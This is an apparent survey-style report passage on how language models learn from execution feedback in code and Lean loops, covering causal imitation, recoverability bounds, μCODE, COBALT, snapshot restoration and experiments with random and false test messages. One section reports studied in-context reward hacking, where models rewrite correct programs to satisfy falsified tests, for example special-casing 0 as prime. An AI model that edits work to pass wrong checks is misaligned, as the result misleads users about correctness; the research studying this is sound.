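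The training data came from an expert program that changed each variable in turn, worked out from the results how the variables were linked, and then took the best action. The agent learned only to predict the expert's actions. Lampinen and colleagues excluded from training every system in which D affected E, directly or through other variables. In the test, the agent had to increase E, and D had the strongest influence on it. Copying familiar solutions would not be enough, because the agent had never seen a change in D affect E.

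The agent still achieved close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of four simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or choosing the variable most strongly correlated with the target. The original training data covered up to 1,277 different patterns of links. With only 428 patterns, the agent did less well on the new systems, and with 195 it did badly.

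To test whether the agent needed to experiment, Lampinen and colleagues removed the first phase from both training and testing. In one version the agent went straight to the goal, and in another it watched the system run without being able to change anything. The agent that watched did better than the one that went straight to the goal, but both did much worse than the one that could intervene. The agent could learn how to experiment from passive data, but it had to run experiments to learn how a new system worked.

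They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that had only been pretrained. In a text game, the model had to find out whether an object's colour, shape or texture earned a reward. It could change one feature of an object, choose the object and see whether the choice was rewarded. The prompt contained four complete example games in which only two of the three features ever mattered. Chinchilla could then solve games in which the third feature earned the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. This result is more modest than the first, because the model picked from a short list of actions and the team selected the prompts that worked best on games with the two familiar features.

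Lampinen and colleagues expect that models fine-tuned by acting will generally develop more robust strategies than models that learn passively. The systems they studied were small, with no feedback loops and few possible experiments. For Lean, their results suggest that a model could learn from text alone, such as people's accounts of fixing programs, to try a tactic and read the result. It would still need access to Lean to do this on a new theorem. GPT-5.4 succeeded in Yao's experiments without Yao training it on Lean. That is consistent with the model having learned the habit from text, but OpenAI may have trained it on similar exchanges.

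### Treating one's own actions as interventions

A model that learns by imitation also has to distinguish its own actions from those of the people it imitates. Ortega and colleagues' prize-and-frog example involves a single choice, but they show that the same confusion can persist even when the model gets feedback after every action.

In this experiment, a model repeatedly chooses one of five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others 25%. The model has learned from an expert who knows which arm is best and chooses it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The model isn't told which arm is best, so at first it gives each a probability of 20%.

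Suppose it tries arm 3 and wins nothing. This should make it less confident in arm 3. If it treats its choice as an intervention, Bayes' rule gives

(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) ≈ 8%.

But if it treats the choice as though the expert had made it, the choice itself counts as evidence for arm 3. The calculation then includes the expert's probabilities of choosing arm 3, which are 0.6 if it is the best arm and 0.1 if it isn't:

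(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75) ≈ 33%.

The model is now more confident in arm 3, even though it lost. Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times, with 20 rounds per run. When the model treated its actions as the expert's, it tended to repeat its earlier choices, and in two runs it settled mainly on a bad arm. When it treated them as interventions, it explored more and found the best arm in all three runs. Three runs only illustrate the difference, but the arithmetic explains why it arises.

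A model can make the same mistake in the arithmetic tactic example. Experts used the tactic on 450 arithmetic goals and 50 others, so when an expert uses it, there is a 90% chance that the goal is arithmetic. When a model writes the tactic without access to the goal, the chance is still 50%. If the model treats its own use of the tactic like an expert's, it will predict an 82% chance that the tactic works, and it may continue as though the goal were arithmetic.

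A model that writes a whole proof could in principle work out every goal, but if it can't, it may be in much the same position as a model that can't see the goal. It may treat its last tactic as evidence of what the goal is, because in the proofs it learned from, the author could see the goal. This extends the argument of Ortega and colleagues beyond what they tested, since they discuss hidden information, not unfinished calculations. If Lean returns the new goal after every tactic, the model no longer has to guess. Ortega and colleagues argue more generally that treating one's own actions as evidence has little effect when observations are informative enough to reveal what was hidden.

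Reinforcement learning normally avoids the problem because its mathematics treats an action as something the agent sets, not as evidence about the situation. For imitation, Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the agent chooses an action, and then an expert who knows the hidden facts reveals what they would have done. The agent learns to predict the expert's choice but has to continue from its own. The expert must be present during training. Ortega and colleagues say that doing the same with only recorded demonstrations is an open problem. A recording can't show what would have happened after the agent departed from it.

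Lean removes part of that difficulty. When a model departs from a recorded proof, Lean can run the model's tactic and return the resulting goals. The model still lacks an expert's advice about those goals, though a search may find a proof from there. A test suite can likewise run any program the model writes, but the private tests remain hidden until the end. If a model treats having written a program as evidence that the program is correct, and the public tests happen to pass, the reward is the first signal that can correct it.

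## Whether an action has lasting consequences

A chess player who loses the queen on move 10 has to play the rest of the game without it. Lasting consequences like this make planning necessary, because the player has to judge each move by the positions it leads to. They also make it hard to learn from results, because if the player resigns on move 40, the cause may be move 10 or any move since. Researchers call the problem of working out which actions were responsible for a result "credit assignment".

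Neither difficulty arises in a contextual bandit, because an action has no effect on later situations. Two research teams have argued that the unit-test loop is close to a bandit in this respect. A model can submit a correct program on the next turn no matter how badly its first one failed. If the same is true of Lean and interpreters, a model in these settings acts only in a weak sense.

### How mistakes add up

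Lasting mistakes have a measurable cost in imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert's actions. Suppose the expert makes no mistakes and the learner has a 1% chance of making one at each step. The expected loss depends on what a mistake costs:

| Rewards and mistakes | Expected loss over 20 steps | Expected loss over 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Each step earns 1, and a mistake forfeits that step's reward and all later ones | 2.0 | 7.2 |
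| Each step earns 1, and a mistake forfeits only that step's reward | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The whole task earns 1 at the end, and any mistake forfeits it | 0.18 | 0.33 |

In the first row, doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the loss. If ε is the error rate and T the number of steps, the loss grows roughly as εT² while the loss is small. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this growth to the learner's inability to recover after a mistake. In the second row, the learner recovers at once and the loss grows as εT. In the third row, a mistake is as permanent as in the first, but the loss grows no faster than εT because the total loss cannot exceed 1.

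### The argument behind μCODE

Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to programming in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* and built a training method called μCODE on it. Their loop resembles Gehring and colleagues', with up to three programs per problem. Whether a program y is correct depends only on the problem x, not on anything earlier in the conversation, so their reward, R(x, y), is 1 if y passes every test and 0 otherwise.

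Their argument uses three standard quantities. Q*(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. V*(s) is the total if it acts optimally from the start. The advantage A*(s, a) is Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which measures how much the agent loses by choosing a. (GRPO's advantage is different, since it compares a response with the average of its group.) For the unit-test loop, Jain and colleagues give

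Q*(s, a) = R(x, a),
V*(s) = max_y R(x, y),
A*(s, a) = R(x, a) − max_y R(x, y).

If the problem has a solution, a correct program has an advantage of 0 and an incorrect one has −1. Jain and colleagues call a task one-step recoverable if no advantage is greater than 1. Every task meets this condition as written, because an advantage is never positive, but their proof bounds the advantage's absolute value. *COBALT*, a later paper (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), states the condition correctly as −1 ≤ A* ≤ 0.

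If history doesn't matter, trainers can replace reinforcement learning with imitation. Imitation normally needs an expert on hand to advise the learner after its mistakes, but in the unit-test loop a single correct program is good advice in every state. μCODE uses this fact in rounds:

1. The model attempts the training problems, and the system stores the conversations and test results.
2. The system trains a second model, the verifier, to score a program from the problem and the program alone.
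3. For each problem, the system picks the stored program with the highest score.
4. It trains the first model to write that program at every stage of every stored conversation about the problem.

Jain and colleagues' proof starts from a known result that the performance gap between two policies equals a sum of advantages over the states the learner visits. If a mistake reduces the achievable total reward by at most 1, the gap over T turns grows as εT. They contrast this with εT² growth in tasks where an agent can't recover from a mistake.

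μCODE's results are mixed. With 8 billion weights, it solved 62.3% of the problems in MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, while a model trained on whole conversations that ended in success solved 57.7%. On HumanEval, a similar collection, μCODE solved 57.9% and the other model 59.8%. These experiments used only three turns, where εT² is three times εT, so they could hardly have tested the difference in growth.

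### What the bound establishes

In Jain and colleagues' loop, a successful program ends the episode, so the total reward is never more than 1 and no action can reduce it by more than 1, whatever the task. Sokoban with a reward of 1 for solving the puzzle also passes the test, because pushing a box into a corner has an advantage of exactly −1, even though no later move can make the puzzle solvable again.

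The growth in errors doesn't distinguish the two tasks either. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the standard bound for a learner that copies recorded actions as proportional to R × H × L, where R is the largest possible total reward, H the number of steps and L the error rate. With R = 1, the bound grows linearly with the number of steps for every task, as in the third row of the table. Jain and colleagues' bound of εT is therefore correct, but it comes from the cap on the reward and would hold even if mistakes were permanent.

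Foster and colleagues also weaken the link between lasting mistakes and εT². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proved that without further assumptions no method can avoid the quadratic growth, even if the learner can question the expert. Foster and colleagues assume that the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. If the expert is also deterministic and among the policies the learner can represent, they prove that copying with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models, reduces the growth to linear. If the total reward is also capped, the bound no longer depends on the number of steps. Slow growth in errors is therefore poor evidence that a task allows recovery from mistakes.

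The remaining claim, which is stronger than the bound, is that earlier actions don't affect whether a later one works. This is true of writing programs, because a correct program stays correct however many wrong ones came before it, but not of Sokoban, where the moves that solve the puzzle at the start don't work once a box is stuck.

Even so, one kind of mistake in Jain and colleagues' loop is irreversible, because the loop ends as soon as a program passes the public tests. A wrong program that fails a public test barely lowers an ideal policy's expected reward, since the policy can submit a correct program on the next turn. If a wrong program passes the public tests, the episode ends with no reward and no chance to correct it. Chen and colleagues remove this problem by letting the model continue after the public tests pass and prompting it to look again for errors that hidden tests might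 reveal. They also score every turn, so the total reward can exceed 1 and the bound on the advantage is informative for their version of the task.

### Training on one turn at a time

Chen and colleagues' method, COBALT, treats the loop as a contextual bandit. A reference model first attempts each problem 16 times, with at most three programs per attempt. The team discards problems that are too easy and attempts that contain no correct program, and keeps up to four attempts for each remaining problem. It cuts these into partial conversations, each ending just before the model would write its next program. During training, the model reads a partial conversation and writes one program, but never continues from that program. The tests score it, and GRPO updates the weights.

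The intended objective, J, is the average reward per turn when the model's own earlier programs produce each state. COBALT's objective, J_step, takes the states from the reference model π_ref:

J(π) = (1/T) Σ_t E[R(s_t, a_t)], with s_t from π,
J_step(π) = (1/T) Σ_t E[R(s_t, a_t)], with s_t from π_ref.

In both, π chooses the action a_t. Chen and colleagues prove that if the policies stay within a distance η of the reference model in every state (measured by KL divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions), the best policy for J_step falls short of the best policy for J by at most

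2√2 (T + 1) √η.

The proof assumes bounded rewards but not one-step recoverability, so it would apply equally to Sokoban. Its bound is also loose. Chen and colleagues report that the measured divergence stayed below 0.0005 during training. If that were the limit in every state, the bound for three turns would be about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, much larger than the improvements they report. The measured divergence is also an average, whereas the theorem needs a limit on the worst case. The theorem shows that the two objectives agree for a model that barely changes, but the case for COBALT depends on its results.

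They tested two models with 8 billion weights on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at turn eight, counting the first program as turn zero.

| Training | R1-Distill 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 22.7 | 32.3 |
| Single-answer reinforcement learning | 27.7 | 34.7 |
| COBALT | 31.7 | 38.5 |

COBALT improved on the original models by 9.0 and 6.2 points. Single-answer training produced gains of 5.0 and 2.4 points, so practice at responding to earlier attempts may account for only about 4 points of each gain. The models kept improving up to turn eight, although the training conversations had at most three turns.

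Chen and colleagues also compare their Qwen3 model, trained with COBALT, with two that other researchers trained by running the whole loop. One used ordinary GRPO, and the other used Wang and colleagues' method, which gives more weight to tests that programs rarely pass. At turn three, the GRPO model scored 30.5%, Wang and colleagues' model 33.1%, and the COBALT model 34.9%. The COBALT model had the lowest score at turn zero, 26.8%, so it gained the most from later turns. The three models had different training data and settings, and Chen and colleagues warn against attributing the differences to the method. The comparison still suggests that trainers can leave out credit assignment between turns without an obvious loss.

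In COBALT, the model learns to respond to test results, but the results in its training conversations come from the reference model's programs, not its own, so they are not interventional experience by this report's definition. This supports the argument that a model can learn what actions do from a record if the record includes the states in which someone took them.

### A policy that already knows the answer

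The optimal policy in Jain and colleagues' argument writes a correct program whatever the conversation contains. It would pass the tests on the first turn and never need execution feedback, so for this policy the unit-test loop is the same as single-answer training.

A real model needs the feedback. In Gehring and colleagues' example, the model learned of the time limit only when a program exceeded it, so the history contained evidence that the problem alone did not. The model could have written the correct program at the start, but its chance of doing so changed with what it had learned.

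Jain and colleagues' results show a modest effect of this kind. Without further training, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 52.1% of MBPP problems in one turn and 58.9% in up to three. The model always chose its most probable token, so repeating the same prompt would have produced the same program. The improvement must have come from what the conversation added. On HumanEval, the model improved only from 59.8% to 60.4%.

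Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real policy differs from an ideal one, and say they keep only attempts with at least one correct program to reduce the difference. Their theory assumes that the reference model can solve the problem from every state in the conversation. The filter partly selects for this property, but one correct program shows only that the model could solve the problem from one state.

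Chen and colleagues' analysis of a separate set of problems shows how much recoverability varies. A COBALT-trained model solved 92.6% of the problems where more than 75% of the reference model's attempts contained a correct program, but only 7.9% of those where fewer than 25% did. Training helped in both groups (the reference model scored 87.4% and 2.1%), but on the harder problems the trained model still rarely wrote a correct program, though in principle it could have done so in one step. They say that misleading feedback or a basic misunderstanding of the problem can leave a model unable to recover in one step.

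The bandit view also leaves out acting to gain information, which matters to a limited agent. A programmer who doesn't understand a failure may run a version of the program that is sure to fail but will show where the error is. COBALT gives no credit for this, because the model's program never affects the next conversation it reads. In *MURPHY* (2025), a wrong program can earn credit if its error message leads to a correction. When a program fails, the system samples several further attempts from the feedback, then works backwards from the last turn and passes their rewards to the earlier programs.

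### Reversibility in other settings

For an ideal policy, a mistake has lasting consequences if an action that would have solved the task at the start no longer solves it afterwards. This depends on what the mistake changed.

| Setting | What persists | Is there a way back? | Does one step suffice for an ideal policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-test loop, or repair of whole proofs | The conversation | The model can ignore earlier attempts | Yes, if the loop hasn't ended |
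| Lean, tactic by tactic | The goals still to prove | Yes, if the system can restore an earlier state | Rarely, because most proofs need several more tactics |
| Interpreter with a persistent session | Variables and functions | Usually, by resetting them or restarting | Yes, because the model can give its final answer at any point |
| Repository in a container | Files, installed software and databases | Only with a backup or snapshot that includes them | Often not, because the agent may first have to repair the damage |
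| Systems outside the container | Messages sent and records changed elsewhere | Not by restoring the container | Often not |

Stepwise proving in Lean is the clearest mathematical example of a setting that is not a bandit. As the `generalize` example showed, a single tactic can put a proof out of reach. The one-step bound also doesn't hold for AlphaProof's rewards, because each tactic has a reward of −1 and the total has no limit. In the earlier example, one way of splitting a goal needed four tactics on its longer branch and another needed six. If the first is the best available, the second has an advantage of −2. AlphaProof can return to a saved state, so a bad branch wastes only computing time. The network still has to learn which tactics lead to provable goals, or the search will use up its computing time on the others.

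Actions in an interpreter session have milder consequences, because the model can reset a leftover variable and still give the right answer.

Software repositories are different because mistakes can destroy things the agent needs. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes environments, such as containers, whose states a system can't save and reload, so an agent has to continue from the results of its actions. Restoring a container's background processes can break the links between them. Repeating all the agent's commands in a new container is slow and may lead to a different state, because clocks, process timing and outside systems vary.

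To work around this, they had a second model estimate the value of several possible commands, and the agent ran only the one it rated highest. On 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports, this raised the success rate of a model with 72 billion weights from 22.8% to 32.4%. An agent that could undo its commands would have less need for such estimates.

Newer systems can undo an agent's actions. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs each attempt in a small virtual machine and saves the machine's disk and the agent's conversation after every turn. It forbids background processes, so everything that lasts between turns is on the disk or in the conversation. When attempts fail, the model reviews them with the test feedback, picks a turn to return to and writes a different next move.

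Liu and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model this way, and it scored an average of 13.9 points higher on three sets of long programming tasks than the same model trained with ordinary GRPO. Part of the gap is because ordinary GRPO made the model worse on two of the three sets. SPROUT also uses detailed feedback on failed attempts, so the gain doesn't come from restoring states alone.

Restoring a state can even be worse than starting again. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) gave an agent a million tokens per run on five programming tasks. Fresh attempts succeeded in 17 of 25 runs, and attempts that continued from saved states succeeded in 6. A saved state preserves wrong code along with useful progress, and the new agent often kept editing around the error. Unlike SPROUT's agent, the new agent also lacked the earlier agent's conversation, so it had to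 rediscover how the project worked.

The two researchers tested the agent on a task they built themselves, in which its progress was stored in a database outside the project's version history. The agent succeeded in 4 of 5 runs when they restored full snapshots, but in none when they restored only the changed code. One of the researchers, Graviet, works for Daytona, the company whose sandboxes they used, and the paper has not yet been peer-reviewed, but the main result goes against the company's interest.

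An action can have real consequences even if a trainer later undoes it, because it affects the choices the agent faces in the meantime. SPROUT restores an earlier state only after an attempt has ended, so during the attempt the agent has to work with the files it has changed. Similarly, a chess player who loses the queen has to play on without it, even though all the pieces return to the board for the next game. Actions have weaker consequences for an agent that can restore earlier states at will, as AlphaProof's search can.

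Restoring a snapshot of an agent does not in general restore the outside world, as *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out. If the agent has sent an email, restoring an earlier snapshot will not unsend it, and the restored agent may send it again. Actions in a sealed training sandbox have no such outside effects, so a model trained only there has no experience of actions that even the trainer can't reverse.

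Limits on turns and tokens make some losses permanent in every setting. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of writing a correct program on each of three turns and learns nothing from its failures. Its chance of eventual success is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. After one failure it is 51%, and after two it is 30%. Useful feedback can make up some of this loss, but the model can't get the used turn back. Tokens run out in the same way. Zainullina and colleagues found that when their agent ran out of context, it had often made an earlier mistake that it could not recover from.

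## What the model learns from the responses

As in the earlier example, three attempts can raise a model's success rate from 30% to about 66% even if it learns nothing from its failures. Better results over several turns are therefore weak evidence that a model uses the responses.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by keeping the loop the same and replacing only the response. They set the message themselves and compare, in Pearl's notation, P(success | do(true message)) with P(success | do(unrelated message)) or P(success | do(false message)).

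| Message | If the model only tries again | If the model uses the response |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | It succeeds as often as before | It repairs fewer programs |
| False | It succeeds as often as before | It changes correct programs to fit the message |

### True and random test results

In 2024, Gehring and colleagues gave unrelated messages to the Llama models they had trained in the unit-test loop. Those models are now far behind the best ones, so the design of the experiment matters more than the scores. They used about 12,700 programming-competition problems from the CodeContests collection for training and 165 for the final test.

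For each solve rate below, the model may write up to three programs per problem. In single-turn use, it writes all three independently, and one counts as its answer. In multi-turn use, it sees the public test results after each failed program.

| Model | Single-turn, before training | Single-turn, after | Multi-turn, before training | Multi-turn, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 11.8% | 9.7% | 10.5% | 16.0% |
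| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 26.2% | 30.3% | 27.4% | 40.1% |

(Some passages of the paper give 38.0% instead of 40.1%.)

Before training, test results did little to help these models. The larger one solved 1.2 percentage points more problems with them than without, and the smaller one solved 1.3 points fewer. Both often resubmitted the same program after a message reporting an error. After training, allowing several turns instead of one raised the solve rate by 9.8 points for the larger model and 6.3 for the smaller. The larger model's single-turn rate also rose by 4.1 points, but that could come from general practice at contest problems.

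The trained models also changed their programs more from one turn to the next. This would help even a model that was only guessing, since three different guesses are better than one guess repeated. To test whether the changes were aimed at the reported error, Gehring and colleagues took an incorrect program for a different problem, ran it on that problem's public tests and showed the model the resulting message. The loop still ended when the model's own program passed the public tests for the problem it was solving, so the model could infer from getting another turn that its last program had failed, even though the details in the message were wrong.

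With random messages, the trained models repaired far fewer programs. Pass@1 (the chance that a single run of the loop ends in a correct program) was lower than with real messages, and the gap grew with the number of turns. This is good evidence that the models used the content of the messages.

Pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds, fell only slightly. Gehring and colleagues conclude that without useful messages the models resort to a series of varied guesses, some of which are right. This is plausible, but pass@10 is also insensitive to changes in pass@1, the chance that a single run succeeds. If pass@1 is 40%, ten independent runs have a 99.4% chance of at least one success. If pass@1 falls by a quarter, to 30%, pass@10 is still 97.2%.

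### How much of the gain needs the messages

In another experiment, Gehring and colleagues withheld the messages during training, so after each program the smaller model received only the request to try again. Its score rose from 10.5% before training to 10.9% on the test problems, and from 8.9% to 12.2% on the validation problems. The model that saw messages reached 16.0% and 17.2%. Practice at retrying therefore produced about 7% of the gain from training with messages on the test problems, and about 40% on the validation problems. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this version of the loop didn't stop when a program passed the public tests, so the model could replace a correct program with a wrong one.

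The larger model depended less on the messages. Training it on single answers raised its solve rate in the loop by 5.4 points over the original model's, while training it in the loop raised the rate by 12.6 points. Single-answer training, which showed the model no test results, therefore produced more than two fifths of that gain.

Training by imitation did much worse. The team collected about 314,000 successful conversations from the original 70-billion-parameter model and trained both models to reproduce the final program in each. Neither improved on the test problems. A model can in principle learn what actions do from records of other agents taking them, but these records came from a model that made little use of test results, so they may have contained few good examples of repairing a program.

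### False test results

A model that relies on test results can also rely on wrong ones. Chen and colleagues, who reduced the loop to one turn at a time for training, studied this in 2026 using 184 problems with four public tests each. They swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each problem, so if the correct outputs were 5 and 8, the altered tests required 8 and 5. At every turn, the model saw one test that its latest program had failed. A correct program fails only the two altered tests, so the feedback on it is always false.

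The table gives the percentage of programs that were correct according to the unaltered hidden tests.

| Model | First program | After one message | After two | After eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 59.7 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7 | 34.3 | 34.7 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained with COBALT | 47.0 | 41.5 | 43.8 | 41.4 |
| The same, with false tests in training | 47.7 | 50.6 | 51.4 | 50.5 |
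| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2 | 25.5 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| R1-Distill 8B, trained with COBALT | 40.3 | 37.9 | 38.0 | 35.3 |
| The same, with false tests in training | 42.5 | 44.1 | 43.1 | 40.3 |

These are net changes, so they give only the minimum share of correct programs that each model abandoned. GPT-5's rate fell 11.0 points from 82.4%, so it abandoned at least 13% of its correct programs after one message, and more if some of its wrong programs became right at the same time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had abandoned at least 26% of its correct programs after eight messages.

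The two models failed differently. GPT-5 tended to change its program to suit the latest message, then change it back when the next message reported a genuine failure, so its score went up and down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often accumulated errors, and its score kept falling. On the same kind of problems with correct tests, its score improved from turn to turn.

In one printed example, the problem statement defines a prime as a number greater than 1 with no divisors except 1 and itself. An altered test required True for 0, and the model added a special case to return it. In the code comments, the model attributed the change to the feedback. The program already treated 2 as not prime, and the comments attributed that to earlier feedback too.

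Chen and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking, in which a model exploits faulty feedback while it works, without any change to its weights. They counted a turn as hacking if the previous program failed the false test in the message and the new program passed both that test and the genuine public tests. Special cases like the one for 0 were fairly rare in most models. More often, the model treated its earlier reading of the problem as wrong and began to solve a different one.

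This result complements the one with random messages. The models were clearly using the content of the messages, because a model that merely tried again would sometimes break a correct program but would seldom produce the exact output that a false test required.

It is less clear that training made the models easier to mislead. Hacking turns rose after training from 229 to 855 for Qwen3 and from 61 to 196 for R1-Distill, and Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies the problem. But a turn counts only if the new program passes the genuine public tests, and models that program better meet that condition more often. The results for the loss of correct programs are more mixed. Over eight messages, Qwen3's score fell by 10% of its starting value before training and by 12% after training, while R1-Distill's fell by 17% before and 12% after.

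The last part of the experiment shows that the models had learned to assume the tests were right. In ordinary training they nearly always are, so changing the program to satisfy them is a good habit. When Chen and colleagues added conversations with false test results to the training data, Qwen3's hacking turns fell from 855 to 85, and its score rose over the turns instead of falling. Its score on ordinary problems from LiveCodeBench barely changed (38.0% to 37.4%). R1-Distill resisted false tests for the first few turns, but then its score fell below where it had started. So both models could learn to weigh a message against the problem statement, but only once the training environment included false test results.

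### Error messages in Lean

A Lean prover that repairs its proofs gets extra attempts, so a fair comparison must also give extra attempts to a prover that doesn't. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports enough figures for a rough comparison. Its 32-billion-weight prover writes a whole proof and can then revise it twice after reading Lean's messages. With 32 attempts per problem, revision raised its score on miniF2F from 88.1% to 90.4%, and the number of problems it solved in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, from 43 to 57.

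Each attempt with revision can involve three proofs. The table therefore compares it with four times as many single proofs, the nearest figure available.

| With revision | miniF2F | Without revision | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 attempts, up to 96 proofs | 90.4% | 128 proofs | 90.5% |
| 64 attempts, up to 192 proofs | 91.4% | 256 proofs | 91.0% |
| 1,024 attempts, up to 3,072 proofs | 92.6% | 4,096 proofs | 92.2% |

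Most of the advantage disappears when attempts are counted this way. But revisions use fewer tokens than fresh proofs. An attempt with revision may use up to 40,000 tokens in total, while a single proof may use up to 30,000. In every row, the prover with revision therefore reaches about the same score with at most a third of the token allowance given to the prover without it.

To test whether this saving came only from having an earlier draft to revise, Lin and colleagues kept the drafts but removed Lean's error messages, in a longer version of the procedure with up to five revisions. Performance fell considerably. It fell much less when they kept the messages and removed the model's earlier reasoning. With nothing removed, 32 attempts solved an average of 92.7% of miniF2F, slightly more than 8,192 proofs without revision. Like the experiment that removed a program's test results, this one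 shows that the details of the message matter.

Lean's error messages may be useful because a few of them recur across many different proofs, so what a model learns from repairing one proof can apply to others. In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) collected a smaller prover's failed proofs and masked the names in the error messages. On miniF2F, three messages made up 52% of the errors: an arithmetic tactic found no contradiction, the proof used an unknown name, or goals remained unsolved. On PutnamBench, five messages made up 55%.

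Li, Tian and Wang train a model to repair failed proofs. It sees only the problem, the latest failed proof and the messages about it, and learns to write a corrected proof. A second model estimates whether repairing an old attempt or starting again is more promising. The researchers report the best PutnamBench results among published provers of about 8 and 32 billion weights with similar computing budgets. Repair can be worth learning because making more attempts without it may not help. In one baseline without repair, the smaller prover solved 10 PutnamBench problems with 64 attempts per problem, and still only 10 with 256.

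A model can also learn to repair proofs it didn't write. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) damaged about 39,000 correct proofs in four ways to produce 260,000 failures, each with Lean's error message and the goal at the point of failure. They trained models to write an explanation of the error and then the correct proof. Training raised the share of unfamiliar failures that a general model with 4 billion weights could repair in one try from 1.1% to 27.4%. The model learned about Lean passively, since none of the training data came from its own actions.

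However, the results by type of damage suggest a narrower lesson. Two of the four methods of damaging a proof replace a tactic or a theorem with a similar one. In the other two, a language model rewrites one or more lines. The table shows how training changed the repair rate of Goedel-Prover-V2, an existing prover with 8 billion weights.

| Damage | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
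| Tactic replaced | 19.6% | 41.7% |
| Theorem replaced | 12.7% | 36.8% |
| One line rewritten | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| Several lines rewritten | 19.4% | 20.8% |

The prover got much better at repairing errors made by mechanical substitution but barely improved on errors that resemble a model's own, so it may mostly have learned to recognize and reverse substitutions. A prover that repairs its own failures, as Goedel-Prover-V2 did in its original training, practises on the kinds of errors it will make.

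### What the weight update includes

A model can use a response without learning to predict it, and most training of this kind rewards only the first. Suppose x₁, …, xₙ are all the tokens in one attempt, including the prompt, the model's own text and anything an interpreter or Lean returned. Let mᵢ be 1 if the model wrote token i and 0 otherwise. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning moves the weights θ in the direction that increases

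J(θ) = E[A · Σᵢ mᵢ log π_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)],

where A is the advantage of the attempt, treated as a fixed number. The factor mᵢ is called a loss mask. It removes every returned token from the sum, although those tokens still appear to the right of the bar, as context for what the model writes next. ReTool and ToRL both use such a mask for interpreter output. The loss function of Gehring and colleagues has the same effect, since it contains only the probabilities of the model's responses given the conversation so far.

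In the proof that "p and q" implies "q and p", the model wrote `exact hp` too early and Lean returned a type-mismatch error. If the model recovers and finishes the proof, masked training makes the model more likely to write `exact hq` after that error, but it doesn't directly train the model to predict the error after `exact hp`.

There is a good reason to leave returned text out of J. The advantage is negative when an attempt fails, so without the mask, training would make the model treat the true error message as less likely. After a success, it would make the returned text more likely. But whether Lean's response to a tactic is a fact worth learning has nothing to do with how the attempt ended. To teach prediction, a trainer needs a separate term without the advantage, such as

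L(θ) = −Σᵢ rᵢ log π_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where rᵢ is 1 for returned tokens and 0 for the rest. Minimizing L trains the model to expect what the environment in fact returned. A failed attempt is then as instructive as a successful one, and a message of 50 tokens supplies 50 things to predict where the reward supplies one number.

Meta's Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion weights from September 2025, was trained in part to predict records of running Python programs, which include the values of the variables after each line. It also learned from records of agents working in containers. This training gives a model direct practice at predicting what will happen when it runs something, which training only with J does not.

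Some masked methods predict the reward instead of the responses. Gehring and colleagues train a separate network to estimate, from the conversation so far, how much reward is still to come. To do this well, the network has to distinguish a message about a small slip from one about a hopeless approach. But what it learns reaches the model that writes the programs only through the advantages.

A model can still learn about its environment despite the mask. The probability of the next action depends on how the network processes the returned text, so training adjusts that processing too. To stop writing `exact hp` in the wrong state, the network has to detect something in the state that makes the tactic fail. It learns this about Lean because its choice of tactic depends on it, but it doesn't need to learn the wording of the error or what a useless tactic would have done to the goal.

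### When competence requires a model of the environment

An agent with enough different goals might have to learn nearly everything about how its environment behaves, since any detail could matter to some goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a precise version of this. The paper uses "world model" to mean an approximation of the environment's transition function.

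Their agent receives a goal and then chooses actions. A goal may be a single state to reach, a sequence of states to reach in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who can observe what the agent does under different goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

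√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof works by inferring probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose an action succeeds with an unknown probability. The agent can aim for at most r successes in 100 tries or for more than r, and its first move commits it to one of these goals. A competent agent picks the more likely one. If it switches goals when r reaches about 70, the action must succeed about 70% of the time.

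For P = 0.5, n = 101 and an agent with no failures, the error is at most 0.07. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the limit rises to 0.10. Longer sequences lower the limit, so even an unreliable agent must encode an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. The theorem doesn't depend on how the agent was trained, so it also applies to agents trained with a loss mask.

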